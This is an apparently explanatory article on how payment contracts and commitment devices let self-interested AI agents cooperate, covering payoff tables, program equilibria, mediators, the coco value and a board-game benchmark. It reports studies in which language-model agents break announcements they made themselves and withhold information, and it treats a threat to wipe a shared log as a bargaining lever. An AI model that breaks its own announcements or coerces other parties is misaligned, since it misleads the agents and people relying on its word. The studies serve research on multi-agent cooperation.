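# Commitment devices and side payments for cooperation among self-interested AI agents

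## Why would self-interested agents need binding payments to cooperate?

AI agents increasingly buy, sell, schedule and negotiate on behalf of particular people and firms, dealing with agents that act for somebody else. They will often be able to help each other but decline, because the helper gives something up and gets nothing back. One remedy is a payment contract, which the agents agree to before either of them acts and which fixes who pays whom under which outcomes. The idea combines two older ones from economics and game theory. A commitment device is anything that makes a future action or payment binding, so that others can rely on it. For example, a general can burn the bridge behind the army so that it cannot retreat. A side payment is a transfer of reward from one player to another, in addition to the rewards from the game itself.

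### Payoffs, equilibria and transfers

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff, or reward, each player gets from each combination of actions. Suppose agent A holds a cleaned dataset that agent B could use. Sending it would use resources, such as computing time, that A values at 4 units, and B values the data at 10. If A sends the data, the payoffs are −4 for A and 10 for B. If A does nothing, both get 0.

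A self-interested agent maximises its own payoff, or that of the person it acts for, and gives no weight to anyone else's. Suppose agent A can send data to agent B, and doing so would lose A 4 and gain B 10. A keeps the data, because its payoff is 0 if it does and −4 if it sends the data for free. The joint reward, which is the sum of all payoffs, is 6 if A sends the data and 0 otherwise. Sending is therefore the efficient outcome, meaning the one with the largest joint reward. But sending the data for free is not a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off, because A loses 4. If B pays A 7 for the data, each agent ends up with 3, so the exchange is a Pareto improvement.

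This calculation assumes that reward is transferable, meaning that the agents share a currency that one can give to the other without loss and that both value equally. Money roughly meets this condition between two similar firms, but may not between a rich person and a poor one, since the same sum means more to the poor person.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. When everyone drives on the left, for example, no driver gains by switching to the right. Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that no player would carry out. Suppose B threatens to wipe a log that both agents use, which would lower each agent's payoff by 5, unless A sends the data. If A believes the threat, A does better by sending the data (−4) than by refusing (−5). B then never has to wipe the log, so neither agent gains by changing only its own strategy.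 But if A did refuse, B would only hurt itself by wiping the log. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats and, in the same way, empty promises.

Developers train language models to be helpful, so the assumption of self-interest needs some defence. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) defends it from the user's point of view. Someone who shares banking credentials with an agent does not want it to donate the balance to charity, or to accept a bad deal because the other party asked politely. On this view, an agent that acts for a person has to put that person's interests first and should cooperate with other agents only when both sides benefit.

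That argument is about how agents ought to behave, and their actual behaviour does not always match it. In the experiments of *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with their own task also did favours for another agent in 86% of tasks when they had 15 turns. The rate fell to 43% with eight turns and to zero with four, though the agents still finished 98% of their own tasks at four turns. Explicitly telling them to help raised the rate to 87% under the same four-turn limit, so they had been able to help but had stopped volunteering. The self-interested model describes these agents poorly when helping barely interferes with their own task, but much better when the two compete, which is when anyone would think of paying for help.

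### Two ways for cooperation to fail

The best-known failure is the social dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define it by three conditions, which must hold for every player:

- the group's total reward is higher when the player cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do;
- the player itself does better by defecting;
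- the player prefers the outcome in which everyone cooperates to the one in which everyone defects.

One example is a village with open access to a forest. Each villager profits from every extra tree they cut, but the forest degrades if they all log freely. Although they would all be better off if everyone logged less, none has a reason to hold back alone.

For A, the dataset example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. A is worse off if it sends the data, because it loses 4 and gains nothing, now or later. Such one-sided help typically arises under asymmetric dependence, where one agent needs another's help to succeed but the other needs none in return. This difference affects the remedy. The villagers would all want to bind themselves to restraint if they could, even without payment, but A would refuse to bind itself to sending the data because the agreement would only lock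 in its loss.

When helping doesn't affect a self-interested agent's own payoff, the agent is indifferent, and theory doesn't predict whether it will help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this case with ten agents that each held information the others needed. Sending information was free, the sender kept its copy, and the agents were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the output that perfect play would give. When the researchers' software answered every request automatically, so that no agent could withhold anything, the figure rose to about 95%. A small bonus for each truthful answer also improved results for the models that had been withholding. The models date from 2025, so these numbers are no guide to current ones. Still, the experiment shows that agents may not help even when helping is free, and that even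 a tiny payment can give them a reason to.

### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard two-player social dilemma. Two suspects can each stay silent (cooperate with one another) or testify (defect). If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three.

Defecting is the dominant action here: it is better whatever the other player does. It gives 0 instead of −1 if the other player cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other player defects. So both players defect and get −2 each. This is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would prefer the −1 they would each get if both cooperated.

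*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this game to show what a payment contract does. The contract changes the payoffs by making each player who defects pay 1.5 to the other.

| Actions (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | Payment | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | none | −1, −1 |
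| cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | player 2 pays 1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | player 1 pays 1.5 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defect, defect | −2, −2 | each pays 1.5 and receives 1.5 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, if player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is better by half a unit in both cases, so it is now the dominant strategy for player 1 and, by symmetry, for player 2. Neither player needs to trust the other or guess what it will do. Because the payments sum to zero, the joint reward in each row is the same as before, and the contract only changes who bears the consequences of a defection.

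In the original game, a player gains exactly 1 by defecting instead of cooperating. A payment of p makes defecting worse by p relative to cooperating. Both hold whichever action the other player takes, so any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice. A payment of 1.5 makes it better by 0.5.

Both players would sign the contract. Suppose player 1 proposes it and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If player 2 rejects it, they play the original game. Player 2 accepts because it gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it. Player 1 can predict this, and it proposes the contract because its own payoffs are the same. A player's outside option is what it gets without an agreement, which here is −2. Once both have signed, the prospect of having to pay keeps them from defecting, so no money changes hands.

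### Paying a single helper

When help goes only one way, the agent that benefits must actually pay the agent that helps, on condition that the help arrives. A contract that only fined A for withholding the data could make A send it, but A would never sign that contract. Under it, A would either send the data and end up with −4 or withhold the data and pay the fine, whereas by refusing to sign it keeps 0.

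Write c for the helper's cost, b for the other agent's benefit and t for the payment. With the contract in force, the helper gets t − c if it helps and 0 if it does not, so it helps when t is greater than c. The other agent gets b − t, which beats its outside option of 0 when t is smaller than b. Both will sign, and the help will happen, when

c < t < b.

In the dataset example, any payment t between 4 and 10 works. A workable t exists exactly when b is greater than c, which is also when the help raises the joint reward. The choice of t within the workable range doesn't affect efficiency. It only determines how the agents divide the 6-unit surplus they gain by agreeing, and they may well quarrel over that. The existence of a suitable payment doesn't guarantee that agents writing their own contracts will settle on one, although Ronald Coase's argument about free bargaining suggests they would.

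The condition relies on strong assumptions, including that whoever enforces the contract can tell whether A helped. Suppose the enforcer recognises help 80% of the time but also credits A with helping 20% of the time when A did nothing. Helping then raises A's chance of payment by only 60 percentage points, so t must exceed 4/0.6, or about 6.7, for A to help. If the enforcer's report were unrelated to what A did, no payment, however large, would change A's behaviour.

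Both agents must also value the currency. If each unit that B hands over is worth only half a unit to A, the payment has to be between 8 and 10. If each unit is worth 0.3 to A, A would need more than 13, which is more than the data is worth to B, so the deal fails even though the help is still worth giving. Willis and colleagues likewise say that their transfer scheme requires a common currency that all players value equally and the ability to enter binding agreements.

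That leaves enforcement, which B must no longer control by the time A has done its part. For example, B could deposit the 7 units with a third party that releases them to A on delivery.

### Why a promise to pay afterwards fails

Suppose there is no third party, and B promises to pay 7 once the data arrives. Backward induction, which solves a game from its last move back to its first, shows that A will not send the data. At the last move, B already has the data and would have 3 after paying and 10 after not paying, so it does not pay. A foresees this and expects −4 from sending the data and 0 from keeping it, so it keeps the data. Both end up with 0, and the 6 units of surplus are lost.

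If B pays first, the roles reverse, and A would keep the 7 units and send nothing. Gifting, which means handing over reward during or after play without prior commitment, has the same problem. Drafting the contract after the data arrives doesn't help either, because B already has what it wanted and would be giving up 7 units for nothing. The agreement has to be in force ex ante, meaning before A chooses.

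David Hume (1740), in *Of the obligation of promises*, described two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest: "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow." Neither expects the other to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Hume's solution was reputation. A person who says "I promise" accepts that nobody will trust them again if they break their word, and among people who keep meeting, that can be enough. Reputation is harder to rely on with AI agents. Operators can start and shut down agents at will, as Wyse and colleagues point out, so an agent may not have the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds doesn't make promises credible either. In the last round, the players have no future cooperation to protect, so they act as they would in a single game. The round before it then becomes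 effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Economists call a promise of this kind cheap talk, which is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats the classic result that cheap talk can carry information when the parties' interests are sufficiently aligned. But the parties' interests are directly opposed over a payment that is already due.

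Language models often do something other than what they, or others on their behalf, have announced. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models one-shot games with a public announcement of an action the researchers had chosen for the model. The models did something else in 56.6% of scenarios, and in games with only two actions they took profitable deviations more than 70% of the time. These announcements may not count as promises, since the models didn't write them. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models write their own announcements over ten rounds, and how often they broke them depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another, while Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Some broken announcements left everyone better off, as when the Llama agents, in a game about splitting a restaurant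 bill, mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. But an agent that has to make a sacrifice first, relying on another's word, needs more reliability than this.

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the unravelling argument. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. They settle the price afterwards. Once the seller has spent the 8, the buyer can offer next to nothing and the seller does best to accept, so a seller who looks ahead does not adapt. Economists call this the hold-up problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played this game with instructions to maximise profit, no seller adapted without a contract, even when the rules mentioned a non-binding reference price of 15. When the buyer held an option to buy at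 15 and no other sale was possible, the seller adapted in all 288 games.

The option also gets around the problem that no court in this game can verify the adaptation, so no contract can pay for it directly. A buyer facing a price of 15 will buy a product worth 22 but not one worth 10. At that price, however, the buyer nets 7, which is less than the 10 it would keep by getting the unadapted product for nothing in the game without a contract. Buyers signed anyway because, under the experiment's rules, refusing left both sides with 0. For both to do better than they would without a contract, the price would have to be between the seller's cost of 8 and the buyer's extra benefit of 12. It would also have to be above 10, or the buyer would buy the unadapted product as well.

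A further version let the buyer decline the option and make a new take-it-or-leave-it offer. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, this weaker contract still helped human subjects, with sellers investing in 67.2% of pairs, against 41.5% with no contract. Between Opus and Sol, it had no effect, and no seller adapted. The result barely changed when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit. People apparently treat an agreed price almost as an obligation, even when the other side can walk away from it. In this one-off deal, the AI sellers anticipated that the buyer would walk away, so they didn't spend money on adapting.

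## What can commitment achieve without payment, and where does it stop?

Game theorists have studied commitment without payment since the 1950s. Two players who can bind their own actions in the right way can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without paying each other. Such commitments fail in the dataset example, where A has nothing to gain from helping.

### Gaining by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by having fewer options, although having more normally helps. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he traced much of bargaining power to "the power to bind oneself".

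One of the essay's examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so a flat refusal to go higher isn't credible. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 on paying more than $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale then has to accept. Schelling noticed that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has reasons not to renegotiate.

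A small game shows the value of committing first. Agents A and B each choose a file format for a joint project, and the work is worthless if their choices differ. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both using X is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both using Y. If the agents choose at the same time, they can't tell from the payoffs which equilibrium to expect, and they may well end up with 0. But if A binds itself to X and B sees this, B can only get 2 by using X or 0 by using Y, so it uses X and A gets 3. If B had committed to Y first, B would have got the 3. If each commits to its favourite format before hearing from the other, both get 0. Schelling described the same danger in negotiations by letter, where each side may have signed a final offer before the other's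 arrives.

In these examples one side commits in order to get a larger share, but commitments can also benefit both sides. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Schelling read this right as the power to make a promise, because few people would lend to a company that they couldn't sue.

An unconditional commitment doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If player 1 binds itself to staying silent, player 2 still does better by testifying, and player 1 serves three years. Player 1 needs a conditional commitment to stay silent if player 2 does and testify otherwise. That works if player 1 moves second and can see what player 2 did, because player 2 then gets −1 by staying silent and −2 by testifying. When both move at once, neither can see the other's move before choosing its own.

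### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can get around the timing problem because one program can read another before either acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two people who each submit a program to a shared computer. Each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. Both people submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

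With the payoffs used earlier, both players get −1. If player 1 submits any other program, the two texts differ, so player 2's program defects and player 1 gets −2 at best. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they play only once, with no reputation at stake and no payment. The program avoids an infinite regress because it only compares the two texts and never has to work out what the other program will do.

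This solution is brittle, because an extra space in one of the files makes both programs defect even when both players meant to cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance ε of stopping the chain. If ε is 5%, the chain lasts 20 runs on average. The last run always cooperates, and each earlier one copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Against this program, a player who submits one that always defects gets 0 with probability ε and −2 otherwise. If ε is 5%, that player gets −1.9 on average, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating.

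*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves that simulation-based programs can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can, unless the simulation-based programs all have access to the same random numbers.

### Which outcomes conditional commitments can support

Conditional commitments can be made through programs, lawyers, contracts or price guarantees. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies what such devices can achieve in general. The first difficulty is that a carelessly worded commitment may have no meaning. If two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similarly, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching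 the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments. If both commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and the commitments don't determine which one occurs.

Conditional commitments become circular when each player's action depends on the other's. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by defining a conditional commitment device as a rule that selects a player's action based on the other player's device. The rule must specify one action for every device the other player might choose, so any pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of actions.

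A divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how commitment can produce cooperation without payment. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and a spouse who switches to a tough one only makes the other spouse's lawyer aggressive. The lawyers serve as commitment devices, and using them is voluntary, since either spouse can turn up without one and choose an action directly.

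Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any finite two-player game, there is a set of voluntary devices with which the players can reach every individually rational outcome in equilibrium, including lotteries over outcomes. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least its minimax payoff, which is what a player can still get when the other player does everything possible to hold its payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is −2, because the worst that player 2 can do is defect, and player 1's best reply is to defect as well. The proof uses the same threat as the lawyers. Both players choose devices that carry out the agreed plan together, and if one player chooses something else, the other's device holds that player to its minimax payoff.

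Lotteries matter when the best outcome requires one player to give way. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. Each player does better by fighting whatever the other does, so without commitment they both fight. Neither would agree to relinquish for certain, since that means getting 0 instead of 2, but both would accept a fair lottery over who relinquishes, because each then expects 5. If the players had to randomise separately, as in Tennenholtz's result, the most each could expect on equal terms would be 3.125, because sometimes both would fight or both would relinquish.

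The two players can make a random draw without a trusted coin. Each player's device contains a secretly chosen number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If either player picked its number at random, the result is random too, so neither can rig the draw alone.

The theorem allows a great many equilibria, including mutual defection, because no device helps player 1 if player 2 is going to defect regardless. The players also have to pick devices that fit together. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an office full of blank contracts, where a deal takes effect only if both sides sign the same one. They expect talking beforehand to solve this in practice. Cheap talk is more useful here than when a payment is already due, because both sides want their signatures to match. Even when the players cooperate, outsiders may lose. When competing shops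 promise to match each other's prices, none gains by undercutting, and customers can end up paying the monopoly price.

### When agents have private information

These results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. When they don't, a conditional commitment may have to depend on facts that only one of them knows. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the theorem to this case, but the outcomes must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player could gain by lying about what it knows. This can rule out every efficient outcome. For example, a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation will sometimes fail to trade even though both could have gained, because each has a reason to misstate their valuation.

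*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes the restriction by letting agents prove what they know and decide whom to tell based on the other's commitments. In its example, country 1 offers to split a disputed territory with country 2, and they fight if country 2 rejects the offer. If country 2 has a strong army, it deserves a better offer, and it could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack, so country 2 keeps them out. If country 1 thinks a strong army unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

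Country 2 can prevent this war by disclosing conditionally, admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself to offer an agreed split and leave the weak point alone. The ability to disclose is not enough without this condition. More generally, DiGiovanni and Clifton show that agents can reach any outcome, including any efficient one, that each agent expects, given its private information, to be at least as good for it as being punished by the others without being told anything.

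DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version out of programs that simulate each other, as Oesterheld's do. It would be hard to put into practice, because an agent has to show that the code it has shared really governs its behaviour, and somebody who reads that code may find the agent's private information in it. They suggest sending copies of the agents into a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code there but report back only what the commitments allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. They present all this as an ideal standard that the AI systems of the time did not meet.

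### Mediators

Agents that can't read each other's code can instead delegate their decisions to a mediator they both trust, which plays on behalf of those who ask it to and has no power over anyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. If both delegate, each gets −1. If player 1 stays out while player 2 delegates, the mediator defects for player 2, and player 1 gets −2 at best. Delegating is safe for player 2 because the mediator never leaves it cooperating with a defector.

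With more than two agents, a group may gain by leaving together even if no single agent would gain by leaving alone. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study how much a mediator must know about the agents' behaviour to prevent this, and identify a natural class of mediators that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against such groups. A mediator can also learn its rule by trial and error. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator this way alongside the agents, to maximise the agents' joint reward under constraints that encouraged them to keep using it.

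### Why commitments to actions can't buy one-sided help

All these arrangements work only if each player gets at least what it could get by staying out. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma easily meets this condition, but sending the dataset doesn't. The dataset example becomes a two-by-two game if B can choose between running an analysis that needs the data and skipping it. The right-hand column adds a contract under which B pays A 7 if A sends the data.

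| Actions (A, B) | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| send, run | −4, 10 | 3, 3 |
| send, skip | −4, 0 | 3, −7 |
| keep, run | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| keep, skip | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the original payoffs, any commitment the agents sign about their actions, even one that uses programs, lotteries or a mediator, makes A send the data with some probability q. Whatever B does, A gets −4 when it sends and 0 when it doesn't, so its expected payoff from signing is −4q. A can get 0 by refusing to sign and keeping the data. It will therefore sign only if q is 0, so no commitment that A would accept can make it send the data.

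The argument relies on A having nothing to gain from any outcome and nothing to fear from B. If B could do A a favour that lowered B's payoff by 5 and raised A's by 9, the two could bind themselves to an exchange, and each would gain 5 overall. Schelling likewise observed that linking two negotiations can provide compensation where money can't. Uncertainty about roles would also help. If a coin toss decided which agent had the data and which needed it, each would expect to gain 3 from a rule of always sending the data, so both would sign before the toss. Neither solution is available under asymmetric dependence, because the agents know which of them will be helping and the helper needs nothing in return.

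An agent can also get help without paying by making a threat, though this is less welcome. If B can bind itself to wiping the shared log unless A sends the data, the threat is credible, and A sends the data because −4 is better than −5. The commitment folk theorem covers this case too. A's minimax payoff has dropped to −5, so giving the data away now counts as individually rational, and that condition therefore protects an agent less than it seems to.

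The payment changes A's choice without any threat. In the right-hand column, A does better by sending, no matter what B does. B therefore runs the analysis, and both gain by signing.

Schelling gives a more everyday example of what he calls a "one-man act". Two neighbours each think that having a scout troop is worth 8 hours of their time, but one of them would have to be scoutmaster, which takes 10. The troop is worth 16 hours to them together, but whoever volunteers loses 2. If the other neighbour does 5 hours of gardening for the volunteer in return, both end up 3 hours ahead. Schelling thought it far from certain that real neighbours would make such a deal. He also thought economics draws too many of its examples from goods that people can easily divide or pay for.

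### Dividing the gains: the coco value

Payment makes an agreement possible but doesn't determine how the agents divide the surplus. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011; final version 2013) singles out one division for any two-player game, called the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. The players must be able to make binding agreements with side payments (Kalai and Kalai, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, 2011).

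Write u₁ and u₂ for the two players' payoffs. The method splits each payoff into half of the sum, which the players share equally, and half of the difference, which one gains at the other's expense:

u₁ = ½(u₁ + u₂) + ½(u₁ − u₂)

u₂ = ½(u₁ + u₂) − ½(u₁ − u₂)

The players cooperate on the sum and choose the actions that make it largest. The difference they treat as a purely competitive game, in which player 1 tries to make ½(u₁ − u₂) as large as possible and player 2 as small as possible. Such a game has a single value, v, which player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can hold it to. The coco value is then

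player 1: ½ max(u₁ + u₂) + v

player 2: ½ max(u₁ + u₂) − v

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they can sell 100. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2. If they pick the same place, they split its customers.

| Locations (vendor 1, vendor 2) | Payoffs in dollars | Half the sum | Half the difference |
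|---|---|---|---|
| airport, airport | 20, 40 | 30 | −10 |
| airport, beach | 40, 200 | 120 | −80 |
| beach, airport | 100, 80 | 90 | 10 |
| beach, beach | 50, 100 | 75 | −25 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn 150 between them. They would earn 240 if vendor 1 moved to the airport, but vendor 1 would lose 10 by moving and won't commit to it unpaid. Without payment, they can still commit to choosing at random who goes to the airport. If vendor 1 goes with probability 5/6 and vendor 2 goes otherwise, vendor 1 averages the 50 it gets without an agreement, and the joint total averages 230. They can reach 240 only if vendor 2 pays vendor 1 at least 10 to move.

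The coco value determines the size of the payment. The largest half-sum is 120. In the competitive game, vendor 1 does best at the beach, where the half-difference is at least −25, and vendor 2 can hold it to −25 by going there too. So v is −25, and the coco value is 120 − 25 = 95 for vendor 1 and 120 + 25 = 145 for vendor 2. Vendor 1 goes to the airport and earns 40, and vendor 2 pays it the other 55.

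Kalai and Kalai give two reasons to share the surplus this way. They show that earlier bargaining and arbitration solutions by John Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all give the same answer when two players can make side payments and know each other's payoffs. They also prove that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the total must be as large as possible and that a player must never lose by having an extra action available. The formula works only for two players, but Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a value for any number of players that agrees with it in the two-player case.

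For the dataset, the largest half-sum is 3. A can keep the half-difference at 0 by keeping the data, and B can't push it any lower, so v is 0. Each agent should get 3, so B should pay A 7. The threat to wipe the log doesn't change this, because wiping it hurts both agents equally. Suppose instead that wiping the log lowered A's payoff by 15 and B's by only 1. B could then push the half-difference down to −7, and the coco value would be −4 for A and 10 for B. A would have to send the data without payment. Kalai and Kalai designed the value to reflect each side's strategic strength, so an agent that can do a lot of damage at little loss to itself gets better terms, even if it never does that damage.

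## How does payment work when only one agent needs the other?

In CT-Bench, a board game that Wyse and colleagues built to test language models, one player often needs the other's help but can offer nothing the other needs. The scoring is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand what two self-interested players should do, how much the help is worth, and how they might divide the gain.

### An asymmetric board

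Two players, P-Red and P-Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4 × 4 board, and each tries to reach the bottom-right corner. They move one tile at a time, horizontally or vertically, and with each move a player gives up a chip of the same colour as the tile it enters. The start and goal tiles are green, and half of the other 14 are red and half are blue. P-Red begins with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and P-Blue with 14 blue and 2 green. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores 0.

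The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that pays for all of them keeps 10 chips and scores 70. On an asymmetric board, P-Red can reach the goal with its own chips, but every route open to P-Blue crosses at least one red tile. Suppose P-Red has a six-move route it can complete with its own chips, and P-Blue has a six-move route with one red tile. Without help, P-Red scores 70 and P-Blue scores 0.

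In the main version of the game, a player can pay for one of the other player's moves. If P-Red pays for the red tile, it ends with 9 chips and P-Blue with 11.

| | P-Red | P-Blue | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Red doesn't help | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| P-Red pays for one tile | 65 | 75 | 140 |
| P-Red pays for one tile, P-Blue pays t points | 65 + t | 75 − t | 140 |

Helping costs P-Red 5 points and gives P-Blue 75, so the surplus is 70. Without payment, P-Red refuses.

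### A payment that makes helping worthwhile

One contract in CT-Bench lets P-Blue promise P-Red t points if P-Blue finishes. The players agree on t before anyone moves, and the software transfers the points at the end. As in the dataset example, the payment must fall between the helper's cost and the other side's benefit, so any t between 5 and 75 leaves both players better off than the 70 and 0 points they would get without the contract.

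The contract doesn't bind either agent's moves, so P-Red can refuse when P-Blue wants to step onto the red tile. But if t is 20, P-Red gets 70 points by refusing and 85 by paying for the tile, so it pays. P-Blue then has an incentive to finish, because it keeps 55 points if it does and gets nothing otherwise.

If P-Blue's six-move route has k red tiles, P-Red ends with 70 − 5k + t and P-Blue with 70 + 5k − t. The payment must now exceed 5k. The surplus is still 70, because the players use 12 chips between them and the total doesn't depend on whose chips they are. P-Red's incentive also grows as the game goes on, so a payment large enough to get it to start helping is more than enough to keep it helping. With two red tiles and a payment of 12, P-Red at first compares gaining 12 points with losing 10. After it uses a chip on the first tile, it compares the same 12 points with losing only 5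 more.

The same contract can also make P-Red pay P-Blue. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 10 points when it finishes. Once the contract is in force, P-Red still does better by helping, since it gives up 5 points to receive 10. But it ends with 65 + 10 − 10 = 65 points, which is less than it would have scored without signing. P-Red was going to finish anyway, so its own promise gave away 10 points. The contract is worth signing for P-Red only if it receives over 5 points more than it pays out.

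### Dividing 70 points

Suppose one player can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in whole points. If P-Red makes it, P-Red demands 74 and the scores are 139 for P-Red and 1 for P-Blue. If P-Blue makes it, P-Blue offers 6 and the scores are 71 for P-Red and 69 for P-Blue. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) point out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that in models with one-sided offers, whoever makes the offers has all the bargaining power. They share Schelling's doubt that bargainers can often commit to a final offer. If P-Blue rejects the demand for 74 and offers 40, P-Red would do better to accept than to cross alone, so P-Blue has little reason to believe that 74 was final.

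John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that doesn't depend on who makes the offers. It takes each player's gain over what it would get without a deal, multiplies the two gains, and selects the deal with the largest product. On this board the product is

(65 + t − 70) × (75 − t) = (t − 5)(75 − t).

With a payment of 20, the product of the two agents' gains is 15 × 55 = 825. With a payment of 40, it is 35 × 35 = 1,225, the maximum. So P-Blue pays 40, leaving P-Red with 105 and P-Blue with 35, a gain of 35 each. The coco value gives the same division. Half of the largest joint reward is 70, and P-Red can guarantee itself a half-difference of 35 by crossing alone and refusing to help, so P-Red gets 70 + 35 = 105 and P-Blue gets 70 − 35 = 35.

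Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, objected that economists often used this formula naively by treating an outside option as the payoff from disagreement. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave. On the board, this means first ignoring P-Red's outside option of 70 and dividing the whole 140 equally, which gives each player 70. P-Red can't do better by leaving, so its outside option doesn't help it, and P-Blue pays only 5. That payment just covers P-Red's costs, so P-Blue gets the entire surplus.

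A payment of 5 leaves P-Red indifferent between helping and refusing. Wyse and colleagues instructed their models to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit, so a model following this instruction would need at least 6.

The two solutions respond differently to P-Red's strength. In the table, the score P-Red could get alone changes, while the joint reward from a deal stays at 140. The first number in each pair is P-Red's score.

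| P-Red's score alone | Nash solution | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |
| 40 | 90, 50 | 70, 70 |
| 70 | 105, 35 | 70, 70 |
| 100 | 120, 20 | 100, 40 |

Under the Nash solution, P-Red gets half a point more for every point it could earn alone. Under the outside-option principle, the score P-Red could earn alone matters only if it exceeds 70, in which case P-Red gets exactly that score. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* calls these approaches split-the-difference and deal-me-out.

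### What happens while the players disagree

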